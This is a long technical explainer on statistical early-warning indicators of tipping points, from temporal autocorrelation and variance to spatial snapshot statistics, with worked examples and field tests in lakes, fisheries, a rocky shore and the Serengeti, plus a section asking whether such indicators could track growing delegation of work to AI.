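# Early-warning indicators computed across many units instead of long time series

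## What temporal warnings measure and why they need long records

Early-warning indicators are statistics researchers use to judge whether a system is nearing an abrupt change. Most come from ecology and climate science, and researchers usually compute them by following a single system, such as a lake, a fishery or an ocean current, for a long time and watching how its fluctuations change. Many systems have no such record, so ecologists have developed substitutes that compare many units (such as pixels in a satellite image, lakes, firms or countries) at one moment or over a few dates. These substitutes rest on the same theory as the methods for long records.

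### Stable states and slowing recovery

A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Some systems have two stable states under the same outside conditions. With the same nutrient input, a shallow lake can be either clear, with plants on the bottom, or turbid with algae, and feedbacks within the lake maintain whichever state it is in. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists rangelands, coral reefs and forests as other examples.

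A tipping point is a value of some driver (for the lake, the nutrient inflow) at which the present state stops being stable and the system moves to a different one. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, stress that gradual change in conditions produces a disproportionately abrupt and sometimes irreversible response. A manager who cuts the nutrient inflow to just under the threshold will usually find the lake still turbid, because it clears only at a much lower inflow.

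The report Global Tipping Points (2023) compares the system to a ball in a valley. As the tipping point approaches, the valley becomes shallower and a nudged ball takes longer to roll back. The speed of that return is the recovery rate. Critical slowing down means that the recovery rate falls towards zero as certain kinds of tipping point approach. Of these, ecologists most often invoke the fold, where the stable state meets the unstable boundary of its valley and both vanish.

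Researchers can measure a recovery rate by disturbing the system and timing its return. This requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal, and outside the laboratory both are often missing. But small shocks hit every real system all the time, so researchers can also estimate the recovery rate from the pattern of the system's fluctuations.

### One equation and its two signatures

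The standard model of these fluctuations is a single equation:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the system's departure from its usual state, and dx is the change in x over a very short time dt. The term −λx dt pulls the system back, and λ is the recovery rate. The term σ dW is a random shock, and σ sets its typical size. If the shocks stopped, a departure would shrink as e^(−λt), and about 37 per cent of it would remain after the return time, 1/λ.

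Suppose someone observes the system at regular intervals of length Δt. Over one interval the old departure shrinks by the factor e^(−λΔt), and fresh shocks add something that has nothing to do with it:

x(t + Δt) = e^(−λΔt) x(t) + new shocks

Multiply both sides by x(t) and average over many intervals. The new shocks drop out, since they are as often positive as negative whatever x(t) was, and what remains is e^(−λΔt) times the variance of x. Dividing by that variance gives the lag-one autocorrelation φ, the correlation between the series and itself one time step earlier:

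φ = e^(−λΔt)

The variance follows from a balance. In each short step the pull towards the usual state removes 2λ dt of the variance, and the shocks add σ² dt. The variance settles where the two are equal:

variance = σ²/(2λ)

As the recovery rate λ falls towards zero, the autocorrelation φ rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit. These two increases are the classic warnings. With quarterly data, an autocorrelation of 0.6 means a recovery rate of 0.51 per quarter and a return time of about six months. If φ rises to 0.8, the recovery rate falls to 0.22 per quarter and the return time increases to more than a year. The variance grows 2.3-fold if the shocks stay the same size.

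As Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, stronger shocks raise the variance just as a weaker recovery does. A 41 per cent rise in σ, the size of the shocks, doubles the variance with no loss of stability. The autocorrelation, φ, is the cleaner signal because its formula does not contain σ, although shocks that are themselves correlated over time will inflate it.

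Analysts often look for autocorrelation and variance to rise together, a sensible check that offers less protection than it seems to. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, compared the recovery rate inferred from autocorrelation with the one inferred from variance. The two estimates are algebraically linked, and how closely they agree in a given record depends largely on its first data point. They tend to differ more in shorter records.

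An analyst removes trends and seasonal cycles from the record, computes both statistics in a window that slides along it, and checks whether they rise. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates this on simulated data from a grazed resource that collapses after about 970 time steps. With windows of 485 points, autocorrelation rose almost continuously until the collapse. Liu and colleagues note that widely used satellite datasets typically hold about 1,000 observations. But according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, many ecological monitoring programmes produce records too short or too coarse for a reliable warning.

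### How long a record has to be

An autocorrelation φ estimated from n points has a standard error of about √((1−φ²)/n). Suppose the true value rises from 0.6 in an early window to 0.8 in a later one, with n points in each. The squared standard errors are 0.64/n and 0.36/n, which add up to 1/n, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 1/√n. For the true gap of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, each window must have 100 points, which means 50 years of quarterly data across the two windows.

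This test is lenient. With 100 points, the true gap exactly equals the detection threshold, so sampling error would push the measured gap below it about half the time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use a stricter rule that requires the gap to exceed the sum of the two margins of error. With margins of two standard errors, each window then needs 196 points, and the quarterly record has to run for 98 years. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a rule of thumb of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. That may be enough for a rough estimate, but two windows of 40 points can only distinguish autocorrelations that differ by about 0.3 or more.

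Measuring more often helps little. When observations are frequent, the standard error of λ approaches √(2λ/T), which depends on the length of the window in time, T, but not on the number of observations. In the example above, each window would still have to be about 18 years long even with continuous measurement. The relative error depends on how many return times the window spans. Estimating λ with a standard error of 20 per cent takes about 50 return times, which is about four years if the system recovers in a month and 500 years if it takes a decade.

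van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, give a case at the easy end. A standing person corrects their balance in about a third of a second, so half a minute of recording covers some 90 corrections. To see what happens at the other end, they simulated four simple ecological models at different response speeds, with 100 runs at each speed, and pushed each one slowly over its tipping point. They kept the last 2,500 points before every shift and tested whether the indicators rose by more than chance would allow. In the overharvesting model the fastest systems gave a significant rise in about 90 per cent of runs, and the slowest in about 40 per cent. Every one of these systems was in fact approaching a tipping point.

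Detection also depends on how fast the driver changes. When van der Bolt and colleagues moved the driver eight times faster, detection fell from 100 per cent of runs to between 60 and 68 per cent, depending on the indicator. This was partly because there were fewer observations before the shift, but detection was still harder when the number of observations was the same.

Warnings also tend to come late because, near a fold, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the distance the driver still has to travel. When the driver has covered three quarters of the way, the rate is still half its starting value. By the time φ has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, the driver has covered about four fifths of the way.

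Scientists have continuously monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation, for example, only since 2004. To study this system of currents, which carries warm water north, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, with windows of 50 years. They calculated that when a 50-year window is just long enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation still takes about 75 years of data. They forecast a collapse between 2037 and 2109, with 95 per cent confidence. The forecast is disputed. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) attributes apparent warnings in Atlantic salinity data to measurements becoming more complete over the decades. The forecast does not rest on salinity data, but the objection applies to long records in general, because measurement methods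 rarely stay the same over a century and a half.

Even a perfect record gives no warning of some shifts. A large shock can push a system out of a state that is still very stable, and external conditions can change faster than the system can respond. In both cases λ need not fall beforehand. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) computed return times from readings taken every minute and found no consistent slowing before roads iced over.

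### Delegation to AI: few data and a fast driver

Adoption is whether, or how much, a unit uses AI. Delegation is how far a unit lets AI carry out tasks or make decisions without a person checking them. If a firm's staff all use a chatbot to draft letters but read every letter before sending it, the firm has high adoption and little delegation. A firm whose only AI system approves refunds that nobody reviews may have low adoption, but it has fully delegated that decision.

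In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, as competition pushes firms and governments to hand over one task and decision after another to AI. Institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve those interests less well, perhaps irreversibly, as that dependence disappears. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

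If the worry is right, a warning would be useful, but the record needed to compute one barely exists. A quarterly series that began just after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would hold sixteen values at the end of 2026. Splitting it into two windows of eight gives a standard error of 0.35 for the difference in autocorrelation, which is larger than the difference to be detected, 0.2. Institutions are also slow to recover. A firm that loses the people who knew how to do a job may need years to replace them, and a return time of two years would require a window of about a century.

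Meanwhile, the driver, AI capability, is changing fast. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) divided AI scores by human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in March 2023 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Test scores are a crude measure of what AI can do in a firm, but a driver that changes this much in 25 months is close to the worst case in van der Bolt and colleagues' simulations.

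Slowing down would appear only if delegation has a tipping point of a suitable kind, which nobody has proved. Some models do have one. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) describe a learner who hands a fraction of tasks to AI and loses skill through lack of practice. If that fraction is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the learner delegates more whenever AI does better, there are two stable outcomes, high skill with little delegation and low skill with nearly total delegation, and small differences at the start can determine which one the learner reaches. Huang and Vishnoi use the model to show which kinds of outcome are possible, and do not present it as a calibrated account of human behaviour.

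Park and colleagues' own model is closer to the theory of warnings. In it, delegation falls back after a small increase at a rate proportional to 1 − K, where K is AI capability relative to human capability, so the rate reaches zero when AI matches human capability. But in simulations with random shocks, human capability collapsed at a K of around 0.85. The formula puts the recovery rate there at 15 per cent of its value at K = 0, so an observer waiting for it to approach zero would have been too late.

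### Three substitutes for a long record

Nobody can go back and collect fifty years of data on AI, so any warning has to draw on many units instead of many years. There are three ways to do this, and they estimate different things.

One approach is to take a snapshot of connected units. Where units influence their neighbours, slow recovery gives a disturbance time to reach other units before it dies out. At any one moment, values then vary more across all units, and neighbours resemble each other more. Ecologists can estimate both effects from a snapshot with formulas much like those for a time series, but these do not give λ itself. A single snapshot is also not a warning, because a high value means little without an earlier date or a comparable set of units to compare it with. Lasting differences between firms that have nothing to do with stability also increase the variation.

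Another approach compares units at different stages. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues suggested in 2012 that indicators might be used to rank patients, coral reefs or markets by how close they are to a threshold. An analyst could similarly order firms or countries by how much they have delegated and see how stability varies with delegation. This estimates the relation between delegation and stability across units today. Using that relation to predict any one firm's future is space-for-time substitution, which requires something like ergodicity, meaning that averages over one unit's history equal averages across units at one moment.

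Of the three approaches, only pooling many short records estimates the recovery rate directly. The analyst tracks how each unit rises and falls around its usual level over a few time steps, then fits one λ to all the units. If the units share the same λ and their shocks are independent, N units with n observations each count as N × n points, so thirteen firms over eight quarters supply 104. Under these assumptions, the sixteen quarters since 2022 would be enough to tell a λ of 0.6 from one of 0.8, which would take fifty years of data from a single firm. In practice, pooling is less informative than this, because eight observations give a poor estimate of a firm's usual level, and a new AI model reaches every firm in the same month, so their shocks are hardly independent.

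Park and colleagues fitted their model to mathematics scores from PISA, the international school test, using the spread of mobile and internet technology as a proxy for delegation. The average across the OECD's member countries, with seven points between 2003 and 2022, could not determine the model's learning rate, because values from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted equally well. A panel of 15 countries, with 102 points over the same two decades, gave an estimate of 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.008 to 0.038. The panel narrowed the range because the countries took up the internet at widely different speeds, variation that the single average lacked. The estimate also depends on the assumption that pupils in Indonesia and Sweden learn and forget at the same rate.

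## Computing variance, skewness and autocorrelation from one snapshot

To compute a snapshot indicator, an analyst first decides what counts as a unit and what to measure in it. Ecologists usually take the pixels of a satellite image or the cells of a survey grid, and measure plant biomass or the density of some species. This quantity, the state variable, should be the one that would jump at the tipping point. The analyst also defines which units are neighbours. On a grid, a cell's neighbours may be the four cells that share an edge with it or all eight that touch it. Lakes might count as neighbours if a stream connects them. After computing the statistics, the analyst compares them with a null, the range of values they would take if the units had no spatial pattern.

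### Three statistics for ten regions

Write x̄ for the mean of the N values in the snapshot. The spatial variance is

V = sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)

Skewness measures whether the extreme values lie mostly above the mean (positive) or below it (negative). If m₂ is the average squared departure from the mean and m₃ the average cubed departure, then

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

Moran's I compares neighbours. For each neighbouring pair, the analyst multiplies one unit's departure from the mean by the other's, averages these products over all pairs, and divides by m₂:

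I = [average of (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) over neighbouring pairs] / m₂

Spatial autocorrelation behaves much like an ordinary correlation. It is close to 1 when neighbours have similar values, close to 0 when their values are unrelated and close to −1 when their values are dissimilar, although it can fall outside that range (MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda, 2024, *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*).

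Suppose ten regions lie in a row along a coast, and plant cover in them, in per cent, is

62, 63, 63, 63, 61, 58, 54, 56, 59, 61

These values are invented. The mean is 60, so the departures are 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, −2, −6, −4, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 90, which gives a variance of 90/9 = 10 and an m₂ of 90/10 = 9. Their cubes add up to −198, so m₃ is −19.8 and the skewness is −19.8/27 = −0.73. The skewness is negative almost entirely because of the two sparsest regions. For Moran's I, the products of the nine neighbouring pairs (2 × 3, 3 × 3 and so on) add up to 64. Their average is 7.1, and dividing that by m₂ gives I = 0.79.

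Now put the same ten values in a different order:

63, 54, 63, 56, 63, 58, 62, 59, 61, 61

The variance is still 10 and the skewness still −0.73, because neither formula depends on the position of each value. But the nine products now add up to −72, so Moran's I falls to −0.89.

The spatial spectrum also describes the arrangement. A Fourier transform splits the row into waves that repeat one to five times along its length, and the spectrum shows each wave's share of the variance. The number of repeats is the wavenumber, so the longest waves make up the low-frequency part of the spectrum. In the first ordering, the wave that spans the whole row accounts for 88 per cent of the variance. In the second, it accounts for under 5 per cent, and the shortest wave, which alternates from one region to the next, accounts for most of the variance.

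### Why neighbours become more alike

Take two identical units that each follow the standard model of fluctuations, dx = −λx dt + σ dW (λ is the recovery rate and σ the size of the shocks), and also exchange seeds, water or animals at a rate D:

dx₁ = −λx₁ dt + D(x₂ − x₁) dt + σ dW₁

The second unit has the same equation with the labels swapped. Exchange moves material from one unit to the other without changing their average, so the average recovers at the rate λ. The difference between them shrinks faster, at λ + 2D, because exchange also evens it out. As the tipping point approaches, λ falls and D does not. Each unit's pull towards its own usual state weakens until exchange with the neighbour dominates. If the shocks to the two units are independent, the correlation between them works out as

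correlation = D/(λ + D)

which rises towards 1 as λ falls to zero. Without exchange it is zero however weak the recovery.

Two units are too few for a snapshot, because their departures from their shared mean are always equal and opposite, and Moran's I is then −1 whatever happens. For a very long row of identical units, each exchanging with the neighbour on either side, the same model gives

variance = σ² / (2√(λ(λ + 4D)))

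neighbour correlation = (λ + 2D − √(λ(λ + 4D))) / (2D)

The table shows what happens when the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, with σ = 1.

| Exchange rate D | Variance at λ = 0.5 | Variance at λ = 0.1 | Neighbour correlation at λ = 0.5 | Neighbour correlation at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

In every row with exchange, both statistics rise as recovery weakens. Within each column, stronger exchange also raises the correlation, with no loss of stability. At λ = 0.5, raising D from 0.5 to 5 increases the correlation from 0.38 to 0.73, a larger increase than the fivefold loss of recovery produces in the middle row. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014) warn in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, a guide to the spatial methods, that correlation can increase because mixing between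 places or the underlying environment has changed.

It is useful to compute both the variance across units and the correlation between neighbouring units. More mixing between units raises the correlation but lowers the variance, and stronger independent shocks raise only the variance, as in a time series. A rise in both is harder to attribute to causes other than an approaching transition, though shocks that hit neighbouring units together can still produce it.

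### How mixing hides the variance

In the table, the variance at λ = 0.5 is about one-sixth as large with strong exchange as with none. The signal, which is the growth in variance as recovery weakens, also shrinks from fivefold to a little over twofold. It shrinks much more in a small ring. With ten units and D = 5, the same fall in λ raises the variance only from 0.078 to 0.088, and the variance could never exceed 0.092.

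A disturbance spreads over roughly √(D/λ) units before it dies out. Here that distance grows from about three units to seven, so a ring of ten increasingly moves together. The variance formula subtracts the snapshot's mean, which removes any movement that all the units share, and this shared movement slows down the most. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) proves this for a broad class of uniform networks, in which every unit has the same number of connections and the same usual state. The variance rises to a finite limit instead of growing without bound, and the limit is lower when the coupling is stronger.

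Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, simulated a ring-shaped landscape with a fold and varied the strength of the coupling and the speed of the driver. With weak coupling, snapshot indicators gave reliable warning even when the driver changed quickly. A snapshot describes the system at one moment, while time-series indicators are calculated over a window in which conditions may change. With strong coupling, the snapshot indicators gave no warning, but time-series indicators still worked as long as the driver was slow.

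In *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, Fernández and Fort (2009) raised plant consumption in a grazing model with a grid of up to 800 × 800 cells. At one level of consumption just before the collapse, the spatial variance was 4.3 with weak mixing, 2.3 with mixing five times stronger and 1.6 with mixing ten times stronger. The covariance between neighbouring cells, their measure of similarity, rose from 1.17 to 1.76 and then fell to 1.46 as mixing increased. Because covariance shrinks along with the variance, dividing it by the variance gives a clearer comparison, with correlations that rise from 0.27 to 0.77 to 0.90. The cells had permanently different carrying capacities, so part of the variance does not come from fluctuations.

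The damping also appeared in an experiment with yeast. *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations* reports that two indicators based on fluctuations rose before connected populations collapsed, but less than in isolated populations. Dispersal between the connected populations may have evened out local variation.

The spectrum can reveal some of what mixing hides. Clarke and colleagues show that a wave with wavenumber k recovers at the rate λ + Dk², where k here is 2π times the number of repeats per unit of distance. Exchange smooths out short waves quickly whatever the value of λ. It has little effect on long waves because their slopes are gentle, so their recovery depends almost entirely on λ. In a long row with D = 0.5, the fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the variance of a wave 60 units long by 4.8, and that of the shortest wave by only 1.2. Variance therefore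 becomes more concentrated at low wavenumbers, a change that Kéfi and colleagues call spectral reddening. They found it in simulated drylands both with and without distinct patches of vegetation.

### Why skewness changes, and sometimes peaks

The equation above pulls equally hard on departures in either direction, so it produces no skewness. Near a fold the pull is weaker on the side of the other stable state. The simplest way to add this is

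dx = −(λx + bx²) dt + σ dW

where b is positive if the other state lies below, as bare ground lies below full plant cover. A unit that drops below its usual state then returns more slowly than one that rises above it, and at any moment the low values stretch further from the mean. For small shocks and units without exchange,

skewness ≈ −√2 bσ / λ^(3/2)

A fivefold fall in λ multiplies the variance by five and the magnitude of the skewness by about eleven. Skewness becomes more negative before a collapse to a lower state and more positive before a jump to a higher one, so an analyst has to know which way the system would tip.

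This holds while all the units are still in their original state. In simple models of vegetation under grazing, the variance keeps rising as the collapse approaches, but the size of the skewness peaks and then falls. One reason is that some cells collapse before the rest. When a tenth of them are bare, the distribution is very lopsided. When half are bare, it is balanced again and the variance is higher. In those models, rising variance together with a peak in skewness looked like an unambiguous warning, but it may come after part of the landscape has collapsed. In Fernández and Fort's model with weak mixing, average biomass had fallen by almost half by the time the variance peaked.

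The peak does not always appear either. Kéfi and colleagues took ten snapshots of a simulated landscape as rainfall declined. Variance and neighbour correlation rose, while skewness kept falling until the collapse. They expect a similar steady trend in yes/no data.

### Yes/no data

Many maps record only whether each pixel has vegetation. If vegetated pixels are coded as 1 and the rest as 0, and p is the share of vegetated pixels, then on a large grid the variance is p(1 − p) and the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). Both depend only on p, so they add no information to a count of vegetated pixels. As cover declines from 90 to 50 per cent, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, then falls if cover declines further. This happens whether the system has a tipping point or is thinning out harmlessly.

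The usual remedy is coarse-graining. The analyst divides the grid into square blocks, replaces each block with its average, and computes the statistics from those averages. If the pixels in a block of n are unrelated, the variance of the block averages is p(1 − p)/n. With half the pixels green and blocks of 5 × 5, that is 0.01. If vegetation forms clumps much larger than a block, most blocks are wholly green or wholly bare and the variance approaches 0.25. In general,

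variance of block averages = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the average correlation between two pixels in the same block. Even an r of 0.1 more than triples the variance for 5 × 5 blocks. So coarse-graining makes the variance sensitive to spatial pattern, but what it then measures is largely the similarity of nearby pixels, much as Moran's I does. If the two rise together in coarse-grained data, they count for less than two independent pieces of evidence.

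Coarse-graining does not remove the influence of p. Kéfi and colleagues coarse-grained data from a binary dryland model in 5 × 5 blocks, and the variance still dropped just before the collapse. They attributed the drop to the data recording only presence or absence.

Practice differs on whether to coarse-grain data before computing Moran's I. Seekell and Dakos (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity as a leading indicator of desertification in spatially explicit data*, did so on the grounds that analysts do not generally apply the statistic to yes/no values. They found that the averaging smoothed out differences between cells and made the indicator fluctuate from one snapshot to the next. The free R package spatialwarnings computes Moran's I on the raw grid by default. Its manual, *Spatial Early Warning Signals of Ecosystem Degradation* by Danet, Genin and colleagues (2026), advises coarse-graining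 yes/no data before computing variance or skewness and treats it as optional for continuous data.

### What shuffling can and cannot test

The standard significance test is a permutation test, in which the software randomly shuffles the values among the units, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times (999 by default in spatialwarnings). It then ranks the observed statistic among those from the shuffled data. For the ten regions above, Moran's I averages −0.11 over all possible orderings, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The observed value of 0.79 is three standard deviations above that average, so a random ordering would be unlikely to produce the smooth dip in plant cover.

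Shuffling cannot test the variance or skewness of the original values because it changes neither, so the analyst first coarse-grains both the real and the shuffled grids by averaging over blocks of cells. Averaging cancels most of the variation in a shuffled grid but not in a patterned one. When Kéfi and colleagues did this with their yes/no data, the variance differed clearly from the null with blocks of 2 × 2 and 5 × 5, but not at all without coarse-graining. The difference in skewness was less pronounced.

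The larger problem is that a permutation test can give a significant result even when the vegetation is stable. It tests whether the values lie in random order, and on almost any real landscape they do not, because soil and rainfall change gradually from place to place and make neighbouring pixels similar. Weather shocks that cover wide areas have the same effect. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) notes that spatially correlated noise can mimic rising coherence. The test also cannot separate lasting differences between units from fluctuations.

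Danet and colleagues offer a stricter alternative, which fits a smooth surface to the grid and draws null values around it. This tests for any pattern beyond a broad gradient, so it suits a landscape with an obvious slope in rainfall. However, slow recovery shows most clearly in long waves, and a flexible surface may absorb these as background and so remove the warning signal.

### Grid size and the number of snapshots

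When the values have no spatial pattern, the standard deviation of Moran's I is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of neighbouring pairs. A grid of 100 × 100 cells with four neighbours each has 19,800 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.007. Coarse-graining it into 5 × 5 blocks leaves 400 values and 760 pairs, which raises the standard deviation to 0.036. Larger blocks give a steadier average within each block but leave fewer blocks to compare. In spatialwarnings, a block may be at most half as wide as the grid, and its width should divide the grid's evenly because the software drops any leftover rows and columns. Setting the options explicitly is safer because the package's defaults differ between functions. Its general function uses 4 × 4 blocks and keeps the sign of the skewness, while its separate skewness function uses 5 × 5 blocks and discards the sign.

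The variance estimated from N independent, normally distributed units has a relative standard error of √(2/(N − 1)), which is 47 per cent for ten units and about 3 per cent for 2,500. Fernández and Fort could still see the variance peak with a sample of only nine cells, but their peak was very large. Exchange between units increases the error, because units that vary together do not count as separate observations, and near a tipping point they vary together over longer distances. Dividing the same area into finer pixels therefore helps little.

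Analysts usually measure the trend across snapshots with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the indicator rises at every step. If the values were in random order, this would happen one time in six with three snapshots and one time in 24 with four, so a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least four. Even with more snapshots, the measured trend can depend on when monitoring began. In one of the two dryland models that Seekell and Dakos studied, Moran's I showed a weak upward trend over ten snapshots. It jumped when the vegetation first broke into a regular pattern and then declined slightly, so a manager who started one snapshot later would have seen a downward trend until the land became desert.

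## How snapshot indicators performed in lakes, shores and savannas

Researchers have rarely tested snapshot indicators on real systems. The 2024 review by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues found 229 papers from 2004 to 2022 that applied early-warning indicators to real data. Only 8 per cent of them, or about 18, used spatial data, and all of those were in ecology.

The tests differ in their evidence that a transition took place. Some ecologists caused one themselves, so they knew what had changed and could leave a similar system alone as a control. Others found a collapse in old survey records from a period when many things had changed at once. In the Serengeti, researchers inferred a transition from a map without anyone having observed it.

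### Fish and algae in experimental lakes

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts: A Whole-Ecosystem Experiment* describes how ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake as a reference. In *Early warnings of regime shifts*, Cline, Seekell and colleagues (2014) evaluated spatial indicators from this experiment, using catches of prey fish from traps around the shore. Prey fish declined by more than 80 per cent, according to the group's earlier report, *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior* (2012). Variance, skewness and autocorrelation across the catches all gave early warnings, and signals were present more than a year ahead. The strongest signal was a shift of variance towards low frequencies, meaning that catches came to differ more between long stretches of shore than between neighbouring traps.

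Whether slow recovery produced these signals is less clear. The ecologists expected the predators to drive small fish into refuges near the shore, and Cline and colleagues attributed the warnings to this behaviour as well as to the loss of fish. Crowding into a few refuges raises the variance between traps immediately, however fast the population recovers. The lake's managers would still have had a year's notice, but a disease that killed the fish without making them hide might have given a weaker warning.

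Two later experiments each added nutrients to a lake until algae bloomed. In both, researchers mapped the lake with a mobile sensor and compared it with an unfertilized lake, but the results conflict. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) found that variance and autocorrelation rose before the bloom, with no discernible change in the unfertilized lake. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (2022) found that the spatial standard deviation and Moran's I gave little or no warning. A conference abstract about the same experiment, *Evaluating Temporal and Spatial Early Warning Statistics of Algal Blooms* (Buelo, Pace and colleagues), adds that the spatial statistics varied widely between sampling dates and overlapped heavily between the two lakes.

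Weather is a more plausible explanation than a difference in skill, which is unlikely because three researchers worked on both experiments. Butitta and colleagues point out that physical mixing can overwhelm the patterns that organisms create in a lake. A survey after a windy night could therefore miss a pattern that was visible the day before.

Performance also depends on the choice of state variable. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes* applied the method to nutrient-rich lakes that were not part of an experiment. The spatial standard deviations of dissolved oxygen and pH failed to signal a second bloom, because organisms other than algae also affected oxygen and pH.

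### A cleared shore and connected yeast

*Experimental evidence of spatial signatures of approaching regime shifts in macroalgal canopies* (Rindi, Dal Bello and Benedetti-Cecchi, 2018) describes a two-year experiment on a rocky shore. The researchers removed different amounts of seaweed canopy, from none to all, along different transects (survey lines), with the intact transects as controls. Low-growing algal turf takes over at about 75 per cent canopy loss. Spatial variance, skewness and the low-frequency part of the spectrum increased with canopy loss, then dropped or stopped rising beyond the transition. Moran's I did not show this increase.

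The standard model allows such a split if neighbouring patches exchange little. In that case, low-frequency variance grows simply because variance grows at all frequencies. But canopy loss alone could also explain the result. A half-cleared shore is a patchwork of canopy and turf, so its variance would rise and later fall as canopy was lost, even if recovery never slowed.

Some of these doubts don't apply to a laboratory experiment by Dai, Korolev and Gore, because their yeast populations have a known fold bifurcation. Dispersal damped the two indicators based on fluctuations. *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations* also proposed a different indicator, recovery length, the distance over which connected populations recover from a disturbance in space.

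Suppose one population in a row is permanently depleted. Its neighbours lose migrants to it and are depleted too, but less so with distance. If λ is the recovery rate, D the exchange rate and s the distance in units, the standard model gives approximately

depletion at distance s = depletion at the source × e^(−s√(λ/D))

The recovery length is √(D/λ), so a fivefold fall in λ makes it 2.2 times as long. Strong exchange, which hides the rise in variance, makes the recovery length longer and so easier to measure. In the yeast, the recovery length increased substantially before the collapse. However, an analyst needs a lasting disturbance at a known place and has to know that D has not changed.

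### Fisheries that collapsed

In *Increased Spatial Variance Accompanies Reorganization of Two Continental Shelf Ecosystems*, Litzow, Urban and Laurel (2008) used trawl surveys that spanned abrupt changes in the Gulf of Alaska and on the Scotian Shelf in the North Atlantic. They measured how much the ratio of cod to their prey varied from place to place. This variance rose one year before the change in the Gulf of Alaska and three years before the one on the Scotian Shelf. They did not include a shelf without an abrupt change as a control.

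Neither case fits the theory well. The change in the Gulf of Alaska apparently followed a sudden shift in climate, and the theory of critical slowing down does not predict a warning before a sudden shock. On the Scotian Shelf the cause was persistent overfishing, which suits the theory better, but Litzow and colleagues could not rule out that high variance was simply a feature of the new state. Litzow, Mueter and Urban noted in *Rising variance as a leading indicator of tipping points in marine ecosystems* that the change there later proved temporary. It may therefore not have involved two stable states.

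A larger test covered 14 crustacean fisheries off Alaska, 12 of which collapsed. Litzow, Mueter and Urban (2013), in *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska*, compared catches across an average of 42 reporting areas per fishery. When they pooled the 12 fisheries that collapsed, variability clearly rose one to four years before collapse. Only four of the 12 showed a significant rise individually. Fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance, so the signal is real, but someone watching a single fishery would probably have missed it.

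Skewness did not rise, and variability stayed high after the collapses, although models generally predict that it will subside. The 2013 study concluded that fishing itself was more likely than slow recovery to have caused the rise in variability. The result also depended on the unit, since in the earlier presentation variability between areas rose before the collapses but variability between fishing vessels did not.

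### Maps of a savanna and of unemployment

*Alternative stable states and spatial indicators of critical slowing down* (Eby, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used vegetation data from 2000 for the Serengeti-Mara ecosystem in Tanzania and Kenya. The pixels were 30 metres wide, so a 2.5-kilometre square holds about 7,000. The analysis suggested that grassland and woodland are alternative stable states there, with rainfall as one possible driver of transitions. Variance, skewness, correlation between neighbouring pixels and low-frequency variance all rose along gradients from grassland to woodland. A vegetation model supported comparing places in this way, but the study had no control area without a transition.

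In *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, Robinson and Donovan (2025) reanalysed the Serengeti data with a trend test that accounts for correlation between successive values of an indicator. Neighbour correlation was among the best indicators, but the trends in variance and skewness were weak and not significant. Because the data record only woodland or grassland, even a clear trend in variance or skewness would have been weak evidence about stability.

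Halleck Vega, Patuelli and colleagues (2025) brought the method to economics in *Spatial early warning signals to assess economic resilience*, which studied unemployment in the 96 departments of metropolitan France over 150 quarters, from 1982 to mid-2019. The variance and autocorrelation of total unemployment gave no clear signal before recessions. Moran's I did better, with alarms that came before the 2008 crisis and overlapped the first two crises in the record.

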